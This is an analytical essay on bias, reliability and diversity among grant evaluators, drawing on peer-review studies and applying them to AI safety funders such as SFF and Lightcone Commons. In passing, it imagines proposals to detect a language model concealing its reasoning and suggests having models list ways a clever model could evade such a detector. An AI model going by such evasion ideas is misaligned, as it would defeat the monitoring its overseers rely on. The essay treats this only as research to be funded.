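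Each additional permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the chance of funding by 0.7 percentage points, from an average of 21.4 percent. Li attributed 0.5 points of that to bias, about the same effect as raising an application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. But the committees also judged these applicants more accurately. An increase in quality equivalent to 100 more citations normally raised the chance of funding by 0.67 points, but raised it by 1.09 points when a permanent member was close to the applicant. Having a close reviewer could therefore hurt an applicant with a weak proposal.

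To see which effect mattered more, Li simulated committees treating these applicants like strangers. In the simulation, about 2.7 percent of the decisions changed, and the funded projects produced 2 to 3 percent fewer citations and publications. In the published version, *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation* (2017), Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the harms of bias.

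At the median committee, an application one standard deviation better than another was about 6 percentage points more likely to succeed. Treating every applicant as a stranger would have lowered that figure by less than 2 points, a small change compared with the differences between committees. At a committee three quarters of the way up the ranking, the figure was 13 points, and in the bottom quarter to third, better applications were less likely to succeed.

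Li's results support part of Habryka's argument against recusal, because the reviewers who knew the work best were both more partial and more accurate. But the NIH already barred applicants' co-authors, advisors and colleagues from the discussion and the vote, so Li was comparing reviewers who knew an applicant's research with reviewers who didn't, after the closest personal ties had been removed. Her study supports keeping a specialist who has used an applicant's results, but it doesn't support letting an applicant's housemate vote.

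Li's measure also leaves out people who never apply. She warned in the American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) that a "clubby" field may discourage minority students or students from rural institutions.

### Experts who are harder on their own field

An experiment at a US medical school found the opposite bias. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, recruited 142 researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of 150 short proposals for research on endocrine-related disease to score. The evaluators didn't know who had written a proposal or who else was scoring it. The team measured how close each proposal was to an evaluator's own work by comparing its subject keywords with those of the evaluator's papers.

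Boudreau and colleagues found that evaluators whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower, on a ten-point scale, than the most distant evaluators did. If only the closest experts had scored the proposals, the average proposal would have moved more than 30 places in the ranking. They think experts notice more flaws. They found little sign of self-interest, since scores changed steadily with distance rather than abruptly for direct competitors, and senior evaluators behaved like junior ones.

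Several differences could explain why closeness helped applicants at the NIH and hurt them here. NIH reviewers knew who the applicants were. A reviewer who has cited someone has also found that person's work useful, whereas two people can share keywords and think little of each other's research. So a funder can't assume that insiders are too generous. If specialists score one proposal and generalists score another, the first may lose a point only because its evaluators knew the field better. Adjusting for each evaluator's overall harshness would not fix this, because evaluators are extra harsh only in their own field.

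The team also measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised scores, but the most novel fifth of proposals did markedly worse. An earlier version of the paper, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2012), estimated that one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points. The researchers could not assign novelty at random, and they acknowledge that very novel projects may really be worse on average.

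The penalty did not detectably depend on how close an evaluator's expertise was to the proposal, so if it is a mistake, specialists and generalists both made it. All the evaluators were medical researchers at one institution, and people with more distant backgrounds might not have shared it. Still, the result gives some support to critics who think alignment funders pass over strange projects, and it suggests that adding experts from a neighboring subfield might not help.

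### Ties to people on the committee

The best-known study of personal connections in peer review is Wennerås and Wold's *Nepotism and Sexism in Peer-Review* (1997). It compared reviewers' scores with applicants' publication records, using 1994 applications for postdoctoral fellowships from the Swedish Medical Research Council, which are public under Swedish law. Women had to be considerably more productive than men to get the same score. Applicants affiliated with a committee member also scored higher than their records predicted. That member was recused from scoring them, but the other members still gave them higher scores.

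When researchers repeated the Swedish analysis on later applications to the same council, applicants with ties to a reviewer still had an advantage of about 15 percent. But women, who had been at a disadvantage in the original study, now scored about 10 percent higher than comparable men. An experiment that put invented names on real NIH proposals found little or no bias by race or sex in the first round of reviews. No one fully reproduced the original Swedish figures for more than two decades. The researchers who eventually did so, using the council's archives, warned in Dementia Researcher that people may repeat a symbolic finding more often than they examine it.

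Misha Teplitskiy and colleagues found that weaker connections matter too. In *The sociology of scientific validity* (2018), they examined reviews of 7,981 neuroscience manuscripts submitted to PLOS ONE, which asks reviewers only whether the science is sound. They measured closeness by steps in the co-author network, where a reviewer's co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two. On a four-point scale, reviewers gave scores about 0.11 points higher for each step closer they were to the author.

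Even reviewers professionally distant from an author were kinder than very distant ones, though neither group had much to gain from the author's success. Teplitskiy and colleagues suspected that shared schools of thought mattered more than favors, since people who work near each other tend to agree about what counts as good evidence. If so, recusing an author's closest contacts removes only part of the bias. The same probably applies to alignment, where an evaluator who trusts theoretical work may favor a theorist they have never met. But without a separate measure of each manuscript's soundness, it is hard to say which reviewers were right.

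### How little reviewers agree

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Pier, Brauer and colleagues recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers did not agree about which applications were better. They also translated the same number of strengths and weaknesses into different scores, despite having the same instructions.

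Discussion made the reviewers look more reliable than they were. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, reported agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Before discussion, agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within each of the four panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so a different panel would have reached different verdicts. When SFF recommenders' value curves move closer together after a meeting, that alone is not evidence that they are closer to the truth.

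These figures probably understate what reviewers can do, because the NIH had eventually funded every application in the experiment, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* explains. Reviewers who can easily tell strong proposals from weak ones may still disagree about which of several strong proposals is best. *Enhancing Psychometric Analysis with Interactive SIA Modules* (2024) describes work by Erosheva and colleagues showing that a sample of uniformly good proposals often produces an estimate of zero agreement, even when reviewers agree adequately across the full range of quality.

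Larger studies find limited agreement between reviewers. They usually report reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from consistent differences between proposals. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, had 412 scientists review 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 scientists reviewing each. The average of three reviewers' scores had a reliability of 0.2, and reaching 0.5 would take 12 reviewers. This sample also consisted of projects that the NIH eventually funded, though half the proposals were early versions it had rejected.

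The newest study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), has no such restriction. It covers 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. Averaging the three to five reviews that an application typically received raised this to between 0.50 and 0.65. Reaching 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, would take 8 to 14 reviewers. However, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU’s Seventh Framework* found very high agreement among the reviewers of a large European fellowship program.

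Hesselberg and colleagues also tested whether similar reviewers agree more, and found that they do, but only slightly. Disagreement was about 2 percent lower when all the reviewers were of the same sex than when they were evenly mixed. Specialists in an application's subject disagreed about 15 percent more than other reviewers, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. The data covered reviewers' sex and age but not their training, friendships or beliefs, the similarities that most worry critics of AI safety funders.

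### Disagreement is not independence

Reviewers can share a bias and still disagree as much as they do in these studies, because each reviewer's score also contains a lot of individual noise.

Suppose a single review has a reliability of 0.25, which is typical of the Norwegian funders. A quarter of the variation in scores then comes from things the reviewers agree on. Suppose also that 15 of those 25 percentage points reflect how good the projects are and the other 10 reflect a shared taste, such as a dislike of novelty. The table breaks down the variation in the panel's average score.

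| Reviewers | Real quality | Shared bias | Individual noise | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 75% | 0.25 |
| 3 | 30% | 20% | 50% | 0.50 |
| 6 | 40% | 27% | 33% | 0.67 |
| 12 | 48% | 32% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Unlimited | 60% | 40% | 0% | 1.00 |

Reliability measures whether another panel of similar people would give the same scores, not whether the scores are right. With unlimited reviewers, reliability is perfect, but 40 percent of the variation in scores is still unrelated to quality.

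Forscher and colleagues found that their reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, and suspected that this was because the reviewers were all counting past grants and publications. Counting these makes reviewers consistent even if it is a poor guide to the quality of the project. Alignment evaluators who all relied on an applicant's reputation would agree for the same reason.

When noise is as large as it is in the table, adding reviewers helps funders with small panels a great deal, even if the new reviewers resemble the first ones. Only 12 percent of each reviewer's error variance is shared, so by the formula for the effective number of evaluators, six of these reviewers would be worth 3.8 independent ones. Alignment advisors may well share more of their error variance, since they come from a much smaller field than Norwegian scientists do.

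### Screening first, then drawing lots

If reviewers can't reliably rank good proposals, a funder could use a partial lottery, in which reviewers reject the weak proposals and the funder picks at random from the rest. Forscher and colleagues raise this option, and according to *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (2018), the team behind the 43-reviewer experiment also proposed it.

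The idea depends on reviewers being better at spotting bad proposals than at choosing between good ones, and some evidence supports that. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a proposal was fundable for 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications, but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones. Part of the gap arises because "fundable" covered a much narrower range of scores than "unfundable".

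Evidence on whether reviewers' scores predict results is mixed. The Scientist's *NIH Grant Reviews Don’t Predict Success* reports that Ferric Fang and colleagues found many productive projects with relatively poor scores, and unproductive ones with outstanding scores. But it also describes an analysis of more than 130,000 proposals in which better scores were associated with more publications, citations and patents. Li's results also suggest that reviewers who know a subject have information that a lottery would not use.

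Suppose 40 of 100 alignment proposals pass the screen and a fund can afford 20. An unusual proposal that ranks 30th would get nothing under an ordinary ranking but would have a 50 percent chance in a lottery. The top-ranked proposal would also have only a 50 percent chance, which is a serious drawback for a fund that expects most of its impact from a few great successes. As a compromise, the fund could support the top 10 outright and draw the other 10 by lottery from the remaining 30, giving each of those a one in three chance.

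A lottery would also keep evaluators from favoring friends among the proposals in the draw, but they could still favor friends at the screening stage. It would not help a novel project that the reviewers all wrongly screened out. A lottery might be most valuable to alignment funders as a source of evidence. The winners and losers would differ only by chance and by the grant itself, so a fund that followed both groups for several years could measure the effect of its grants.

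### Three to six judges from a small pool

An NIH committee meeting has about 30 reviewers, and typically two of them have cited a given applicant. If both step aside, 28 can still vote. Alignment panels are far smaller, so each recusal reduces the reliability of their average score more. If each review has a reliability of 0.25, losing one of three reviewers lowers the reliability of the average from 0.50 to 0.40, while losing one of six lowers it from 0.67 to 0.63. These figures account only for the added noise, and the loss is greater if the person who leaves is the one who understood the project.

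The NIH can also call in a temporary reviewer who knows the subject but not the applicant. In a field as small as alignment, there may be no such person. Li's results provide little evidence about that situation, because they depend on comparing close reviewers with distant ones on the same committee.

Using more reviewers would reduce the noise, but the field is short of them. If single reviews were no more reliable than this, an average score with a reliability of 0.75 would require nine reviews per application. For the LTFF's 878 applications in a year, that would have been about 7,900 reviews. At an hour each, they would have occupied more than four people full-time, in a field with perhaps a few dozen full-time grant investigators. A fund could save most of that effort by reserving the extra reviews for proposals close to its funding threshold.

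Choosing better reviewers may help as much as adding more. *Top Researchers on Committees* (2026) studied Italian academic promotions, for which the state assigns committee members at random. Committees with better-published members chose candidates who later received more citations, and these members also got their colleagues to work harder. But two years of service reduced an evaluator's output by about 20 percent of a typical year's publications. Alignment could lose considerable research this way, because its best judges are often also among its best researchers.

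Language models are a cheaper source of additional opinions. In *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, Sandström and Thelwall (2026) had several models score 142 of the Swedish fellowship applications from 1994. The models' scores correlated at 0.34 with one another on average, but only at 0.22 with the experts' scores. Even the best model agreed with the experts only about half as well as the experts agreed among themselves. These were medium-sized models that a funder could run on its own computers, so stronger ones may do better. But if the models on a panel agree with each other more than with the experts, the panel would add fewer separate opinions than its size suggests.

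The largest obstacle to applying this research to AI safety funding is the lack of a comparable measure of success. Citations cannot be used to judge a lobbying campaign or a training course, and much alignment research appears on websites where nobody systematically counts citations. Even for published papers, many citations come from researchers who read the same authors and depend on the same funders. If the whole field overrated an approach, evaluators would fund it, researchers would cite it, and a study like Li's would count the shared mistake as good judgment.

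## Which differences between evaluators would reduce shared mistakes

If most of a field overrates an approach, a panel drawn from that field will probably overrate it too. To avoid this, a funder needs at least one evaluator who would judge the approach differently, and a different nationality or degree does not guarantee that.

Nobody seems to have compared kinds of diversity among people who choose AI safety grants. Any ranking of these kinds therefore has to be based on reasoning about how many grants a shared mistake would affect, and how directly a given difference between evaluators would help prevent it.

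### Six kinds of difference, from most to least useful

Differences in evaluators' theories of what alignment requires probably matter most, because a wrong theory can distort an evaluator's judgment of dozens of proposals. Evaluators who expect advanced AI to resemble today's models will value experiments on those models, while those who expect something quite different may prefer agent foundations, the mathematical study of how any agent could reason and pursue goals. Mowshowitz wrote in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he still valued agent foundations and other research outside the mainstream. He gave low priority to training programs, partly because he expected other SFF recommenders to support them. A panel with him and a keen supporter of experiments and training would overlook less than either would alone, but training would go unfunded if every recommender left it to the others.

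The theories also have to be relevant to the decision. Three alignment theorists with rival views who assess a lobbying campaign may all be equally ignorant of how Congress works, in which case they would make the same mistakes about politics despite looking like a varied panel.

The next most useful difference is in the evaluators' sources of information. It matters less because a false fact usually affects one applicant rather than a whole class of proposals, but it helps even when the evaluators share a theory. For the two researchers who want to detect when a language model conceals its reasoning, one evaluator could phone their last employer while another reruns the code from their last paper. An employer with a grudge might mislead the first evaluator but wouldn't affect the second evaluator's results.

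Evaluators who rely on the same summary could all miss a proposal's main flaw if the summary omits it, whatever their mix of backgrounds. A Main Track recommender in SFF's 2026 round wrote in *SFF is very suboptimal* that applications were so long that the recommender probably read none in full, and that panel members often worked from AI summaries.

People from other disciplines know tests that alignment researchers may not think of. A statistician might notice that the two researchers plan to test their detector on the same examples they used to build it. This helps most when the proposal comes from another field. According to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK's Alignment Project is supporting economists at Yale and MIT who apply the theory of incentives and information to the control of AI. A machine learning expert could judge whether the work suits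 real AI systems, but might not know whether the economics is new.

Different degrees are weak evidence that evaluators will make different mistakes. A physicist, a philosopher and an economist who all learned about alignment from the same website ten years ago may now use the same arguments. Adding evaluators from neighboring specialties may not help either if the whole profession shares a bias. In the medical school experiment on grant reviews, reviewers penalized novelty about equally whether their specialty was close to the proposal's topic or distant from it.

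Choosing evaluators who do not depend on the same donors and employers removes a shared incentive, but the evaluators may still share beliefs. This independence helps most when a proposal could embarrass someone. An evaluator who depends on an AI company's shareholders has a reason to find fault with a plan to investigate that company, and a tenured professor without such ties does not have that reason. When a theoretical proposal threatens nobody's income, the professor's independence makes no difference, and both may reject it for the same bad reason.

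Evaluators who live in different places hear different gossip and know different local facts. For example, SFF recommended $336,000 for the Singapore AI Safety Hub in 2025, and an evaluator in Singapore could easily find out whether local officials take such a group seriously. The same evaluator would have no advantage in judging the two researchers' detector, and might know of the researchers only through websites that the rest of the panel reads too.

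Differences in sex, age, ethnicity or class are the easiest to see but probably the least reliable for reducing shared mistakes about alignment. They can help when personal experience is relevant to a proposal. Someone who was once the only woman in a training program may see why a plan to recruit more women would fail, but that experience won't help her judge whether a detector works. In the Norwegian grant records, mixing the sexes barely changed how much reviewers disagreed. A funder may have other good reasons to want a demographically mixed panel, such as fairness to candidates or applicants' trust, and these hold even if the panel makes the same grants.

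The six kinds of difference overlap. A funder that hires a computer security professor in Brazil might gain a new theory, new information, another discipline and an independent employer. It would gain much less from hiring a Brazilian who has spent ten years in Berkeley alignment groups, though both hires would appear to add the same geographic diversity.

### What SFF's three panels funded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published results allow a rough test. Since 2024 the fund has run two smaller panels beside its Main Track. Its *S-Process Tracks* describes them as separate sets of recommenders who focus on particular values. Recommenders on the Freedom Track look for work that protects free speech, individual liberties and self-government, and those on the Fairness Track for work that spreads AI's benefits widely and resists monopoly and discrimination. Recommenders on any track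 can fund any eligible applicant.

| Track | Named recommenders in 2024 | Named recommenders in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main | Scott Alexander (blogging, psychiatry), Benjamin Todd (career advice), Deger Turan (forecasting) | Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares (both MIRI), Nathan Labenz (podcasting about AI), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh (AI governance research) |
| Freedom | Zvi Mowshowitz (writing about AI), Nell Watson (AI ethics) | The same two |
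| Fairness | Irene Solaiman (AI policy) | Solaiman, Atoosa Kasirzadeh (philosophy and AI ethics), Bálint Gyevnár (explainable AI) |

In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 results, the Fairness Track gave $2,103,000 of its $2,255,000, or 93 percent, to nine groups that got nothing from the Main Track. The largest amounts were $419,000 for the AI Objectives Institute, $365,000 for a professor's work at the University of California, Berkeley, and $326,000 for Brown University's AI Governance Lab. The Freedom Track gave $1,822,000 of its $3,286,000, or 55 percent, to 22 groups that the Main Track didn't fund.

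Five of the nine Fairness groups were at universities. The only university listed as receiving Main Track money that year was the Australian National University, with $4,000. So the Fairness recommenders were funding a different part of the research world, not just reordering the Main Track's favorites.

Some of that difference probably arose before anyone compared the applications. Applicants normally enter the round by receiving a quick advance called a Speculation Grant. The published results list one for every group that the Main or Freedom Track supported in 2024, but none for eight of the nine groups. Those eight, which received 83 percent of the Fairness Track's money, must have entered another way, perhaps because a recommender added them directly. In 2025, groups with a Speculation Grant received all but $5,000 of the track's money, and the share going to groups that the Main Track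 had passed over fell to 68 percent. The panel's membership may also have changed between the two years, so the pool of applicants is only one possible explanation. Still, the drop suggests that new evaluators can add more when they also bring in new applicants.

### Why different grants may not mean independent judgment

The tracks had different instructions as well as different members. If SFF had told the Main Track's six recommenders to look for fairness, they too would have funded different groups. To separate the effect of instructions from the effect of membership, the fund would have to give the same instructions to two different panels, or different instructions to the same panel.

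The Main Track may also have given the group a zero only because the Fairness Track had already met the group's need, or because the one Main Track member who liked the group had to recuse himself.

Ordinary noise could also produce much of the difference. When researchers had four similar panels score the same NIH applications, the panels hardly agreed. SFF has never had two Main Tracks assess the same applicants, so nobody knows how much two ordinary panels would disagree.

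The 2025 round had about 120 proposals, and the Main Track funded 60 of those on the published list. A panel choosing proposals at random would therefore have sent about half its money to groups that got nothing from the Main Track. The Fairness Track sent 68 percent of its money to such groups, which is higher, but not by much.

The 2025 results are also harder to interpret because, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund warned, recommenders often worked outside their own tracks, which made the distinctions between tracks less meaningful. For example, applications that targeted only fairness received $3.6 million, twice what the Fairness recommenders directed in total, so other recommenders directed at least half of it. The Freedom Track directed $14 million, more than three times the top of the fund's estimated range.

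A test that counts two panels as disagreeing only when one gives nothing can miss large differences between them. In 2025, a research organization got $1,002,000 from the Freedom Track and $12,000 from the Main Track, which this test would count as agreement. A fairer test would also count it as disagreement when a group got less than a tenth as much from the Main Track as from the other track.

| Share of the track's money that went to | Fairness, 2024 | Freedom, 2024 | Fairness, 2025 | Freedom, 2025 |
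|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups with nothing from the Main Track | 93% | 55% | 68% | 19% |
| Groups with nothing, or less than a tenth as much, from the Main Track | 93% | 61% | 68% | 61% |

The Freedom Track seems to have moved much closer to the Main Track in 2025 by the stricter measure, but the looser measure shows no change. The cutoff of a tenth is arbitrary, and raising it to an eighth would increase the Freedom Track's 2024 figure to 71 percent. In both years, the Freedom Track gave most of its money to groups that received little or none from the Main Track, although in 2025 the two tracks often funded the same groups.

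None of this shows that the extra grants were good ones, because a panel choosing at random would also have funded groups the Main Track ignored. Someone would have to follow up the Fairness Track's university labs and the Main Track's grantees a few years later to find out whether the Fairness Track corrected mistakes or made new ones.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund kept the three tracks for 2026 and scheduled the main results for September, so the same calculation should be possible for a third year. The comparison with earlier years will be imperfect, however. *SFF is very suboptimal* reports that the fund had recently tried new eligibility policies, partly to avoid spending a large share of its money on advocacy. If all three tracks fund less advocacy than before, the cause could be the new rules rather than similar thinking among the recommenders.

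### Ways to keep judgments apart

Choosing evaluators who differ from one another doesn't help if the procedure then gives them the same information or pushes them toward the same answer. Funders have tried several procedures that could prevent this, though most also had other purposes.

| Design | Who uses it | Main cost | What it leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private scores before discussion | LTFF and SFF, in part | A short delay | Shared reading and conflicts of interest |
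| Rotating recommenders | SFF | Lost experience | Dependence on one donor |
| Public searches for recommenders | SFF | Time spent vetting strangers | The donor's final choice |
| Separate budgets | SFF, Lightcone Commons | A harmful project needs only one backer | Dependence on one donor |
| Matching pledges | SFF | Complicated rules and perhaps unclaimed money | Who selects the groups |
| Regrantors | Manifund, Lightcone Commons | Few checks on each grant | Conflicts of interest |
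| Government panels | UK AI Security Institute | Months of waiting | Company money in the program |
| AI models as evaluators | SFF and Lightcone Commons, as assistants | Checking the models' work | Errors that models share |
| Audits of rejected applications | No AI safety funder, as far as the public record shows | About $1,500 per application | Errors in the current round |

Private scoring is the easiest of these to adopt. Each evaluator records a judgment before seeing anyone else's, and the panel then debates. *Long-Term Future Fund* (2019) describes a mixture of independent voting and consensus discussion. SFF's recommenders have initial and final value curves, but they can read one another's notes while they work, so their initial curves may not be independent. At Lightcone Commons, evaluators can see one another's rankings by default. Either organization could hide early judgments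 until everyone has submitted one.

The discussion is still worth having. In SFF's 2026 round, one recommender's curves implied that no applicant could use more than $1.7 million. A colleague objected, and the recommender raised the limit for some groups. A participant, possibly the same recommender, thought the original figures made more sense in context. If the fund keeps the curves from before and after the discussion, it can see whether discussion mostly corrects errors like this or mostly moves people toward whoever argues best.

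### Rotation, searches and separate budgets

Rotating recommenders limits how long one person's blind spot can influence a fund, and choosing them partly by chance makes it harder for the donor to pick only people he already agrees with. But according to *SFF is very suboptimal*, most recommenders are new to the task and get little training, and nobody follows an applicant from year to year. Inexperienced people with little time may all fall back on the same shortcuts, such as relying on an applicant's reputation. In 2026 the fund nominally asked recommenders for 30 hours of work and had about 200 proposals, which allows nine minutes for each. Recommenders had to form opinions on only 50, which allows 36 minutes each. Mowshowitz wrote in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he felt starved for time even though he already knew many of the applicants.

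The recommenders also receive a list that the speculators have already filtered. Shapira (2026), in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!*, wrote that there were about 40 speculators, with budgets of around $250,000 each. Shapira, a Main Track recommender that year, added that an advance helps an applicant later, because it shows that someone knowledgeable found the project promising. Replacing all twelve recommenders would therefore do little to correct any prejudice the speculators share.

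SFF's reward system also works against variety. According to Shapira, speculators and recommenders who find great projects get bigger budgets in later rounds. If the donor decides which projects were great, ambitious recommenders will learn to predict his taste, and their choices could converge over several rounds.

For its 2026 rounds, SFF posted a request on LessWrong for suggestions of new recommenders, including experts on climate change, animal welfare, freedom and fairness, and of networks where it might find them. Anyone could reply, but most people who saw the request would already have been readers of LessWrong, the rationalist community's main website. A notice in a computer security journal or a political science newsletter would reach more people who think differently from those readers, and fewer who know the fund.

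Separate budgets let a recommender act on an unusual judgment after the discussion ends, since she doesn't have to persuade anyone else to fund it. SFF also lets recommenders publicly disown a grant they cannot stop. Two did so in 2025 for a recommended $667,000 to Ovelle Bio, and two did so in 2024 for $119,000 to the Charter Cities Institute. Other donors can then see that the panel disagreed, though disowning a grant publicly could also damage a good group that two people misjudged.

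*SFF Grant & Application Announcements* describes an Initiative Committee, set up by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in 2024, that makes grants without receiving proposals. The committee can reach people who would never apply, but its members can only consider projects they have heard of. This approach would therefore probably make a well-connected panel rely even more on its connections.

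### Matching pledges

A matching pledge makes part of a grant depend on other donors. SFF promises to match outside donations to a group at an agreed rate, up to a limit. To claim all of a $300,000 pledge, a group would have to raise $100,000 elsewhere if SFF gave $3 for each outside dollar, or $600,000 if it gave 50 cents.

The fund introduced these pledges in 2025 and hoped they would diversify funding and make grantees more independent. They made up about $9.7 million, or 28 percent, of that year's $34.3 million. The software also boosted applicants who accepted a pledge, because it counted the outside money the pledge would attract.

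Matching pledges can add a second opinion, since SFF's money moves only if someone else is willing to give. At a low matching rate, outsiders have to contribute more than SFF does, so their opinion counts for more. But donors who give because SFF has endorsed a group are relying on its judgment, so their gifts make the group less dependent on one donor without reducing shared error. Pledges also suit groups that already have many supporters. An obscure theorist whom only one recommender understands might never attract the donations needed to claim the money.

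The system may not reflect what the recommenders think. *SFF is very suboptimal* guesses that most of them didn't understand how the pledges worked, and says the fund explained the details only at the very end of the process. Some probably left the settings at their default values. If several people leave the same wrong default in place, the software creates a correlated error unrelated to their backgrounds.

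Habryka intends to drop the special treatment of pledges at Lightcone Commons. Applicants can still ask for matching funds, but the evaluators will have to judge whether a match makes a grant more cost-effective.

### Lightcone Commons' first round

In some ways Lightcone Commons allows more independence than SFF does. Evaluators don't have to attend meetings or talk to each other, and they can ignore applications outside their expertise. There are no tracks, so nobody tells them which values to emphasize. But if evaluators specialize, an application in a narrow field may get only one serious reading.

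SFF and Lightcone Commons are separate platforms, but some of the same people advise both. The launch announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, lists seven confirmed evaluators for the first round. Four of them (Mowshowitz, Soares, Yudkowsky and Habryka) are also among the SFF speculators Shapira named in 2026, and Mowshowitz was an SFF recommender that year as well. An applicant who failed at SFF because these four doubted the project would meet the same doubts at Lightcone Commons. The funding overlaps too, since Tallinn pays for all of SFF's main round and offered up to about half of the money for Lightcone Commons' first round.

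*Lightcone Commons* explains that people could become evaluators at the launch only if Habryka chose them or a participating funder brought them in. Habryka hoped to recruit ten more people, who had not agreed to take part, including a journalist, a team leader at Google DeepMind and the managing director of a hedge fund. Their occupations differ, but the hedge fund director has also written well-regarded reviews of AI safety charities, so he is closer to the field than his job title suggests. Funders who bring in people Habryka has never met are more likely to add independent judgment.

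Pay could make the evaluators' opinions more alike. Their 2 percent fee on a $20 million round comes to about $400,000. If ten people shared it equally, each would earn $40,000 for perhaps 60 to 80 hours of work in the first round. An evaluator whose opinions no donor shares earns nothing. This rewards evaluators for convincing donors, which is good if donors can recognize sound judgment but bad if they mostly favor opinions they already hold.

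According to Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy*, the first round's grants have been decided. The number of grants will be weak evidence about the evaluators' independence. Better evidence would be how much money went to projects that only one evaluator ranked highly, and whether Habryka or a funder chose that evaluator.

### Regrantors who gamble on the next round

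A regrantor decides alone, so no committee can talk her out of an unusual idea. Direct grantors at Lightcone Commons also decide alone, but they may get a refund in the next full round.

That refund changes which projects a grantor will fund. Suppose she starts with $100,000 and makes ten grants of $10,000. If the evaluators later give all ten projects at least that much, she gets her whole budget back. If they fund only three, she gets back $30,000. She therefore does best by predicting what the evaluators will approve, so her grants repeat their judgment earlier instead of adding an independent one. Habryka encourages funders to top up the budgets of grantors whose projects turn out well and to refund part of the money for near misses. This would help as long as someone other than those evaluators decides which projects turned out well.

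Mowshowitz thinks large regranting organizations tend to be bureaucratic and make correlated mistakes. He offers no data, but the refund shows how grantors could make correlated mistakes even when each acts alone.

### A panel outside the field

The UK government's Alignment Project uses expert reviewers and a moderation board, and attracts applicants the Bay Area funders may never hear from. Its first round drew more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The 60 successful projects include work in mathematics, economics and cognitive science as well as machine learning.

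The expert reviewers gave in-depth reviews to only 101 of the 800 applications. An initial assessment of relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and team quality had eliminated the rest, so whoever carried it out had more influence on the outcome than the experts did. The 101 applicants who passed the initial assessment then worked with the institute's staff to improve their plans and their explanations of how their work would have an effect. That probably made the proposals better, but it may also have made them more alike.

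The panel has some ties to the field's other sources of money. AISI lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the project's partners, along with Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. A government panel like this brings different disciplines and information, but it is only partly independent of AI companies. An applicant who wants to investigate one of those companies might still do better with a donor who owns no shares in any of them.

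### AI models as extra evaluators

SFF and Lightcone Commons already use language models to assist evaluators. SFF added between five and ten AI features in 2026. One suggests improvements to a recommender's notes, based on seven qualities shared by the most useful notes from past rounds. SFF describes it as a nudge and not a requirement. Mowshowitz found that year's tools very helpful.

If AI models share errors about grants as much as the AI judges did in recent experiments, a panel of them would add few independent opinions. A funder should not treat agreement among five models as five independent endorsements.

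AI assistance can also make human evaluators more alike. If all twelve recommenders accept the same suggestions, their notes will cover the same seven features, and anything else may get less attention. Lightcone Commons gives its evaluators a budget for running models and lets them build their own methods, which should make their errors somewhat less alike. Giving the models different jobs would probably help most. One might look for earlier attempts at the two researchers' idea, another might rerun their code, and a third might list ways a clever model could evade their detector. The human evaluators would then have more evidence to consider when they disagree.

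### Going back to the rejects

All these designs try to prevent shared mistakes, but a funder can also use an audit to look for ones that have already happened. It could draw 50 rejected applications at random and pay outsiders to reassess them without telling them what the original panel decided. At ten hours per application and $150 an hour, this would cost $75,000, less than 1 percent of what the LTFF granted in the year to March 2023. The funder should mix in some successful applications, because reviewers who know that every application was rejected will tend to assume the rejections were right.

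The auditors must differ from the original panel in a way that bears on the decision. If they learned about alignment from the same few authors as the panel, they would reject the same projects, and the funder would wrongly take the agreement as proof that the panel was right. An economist, a security specialist and an alignment researcher with an unpopular theory would make a better team than three experienced grantmakers from a rival fund.

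After a few years, the auditors could also check the results of rejected projects that found money elsewhere. If university labs that one panel turned down keep producing results that the field uses, the panel probably underrates university labs. Projects funded elsewhere aren't a random sample of the rejections, because another funder chose them. The check would also miss projects that every funder wrongly rejected, since those leave no results to examine.
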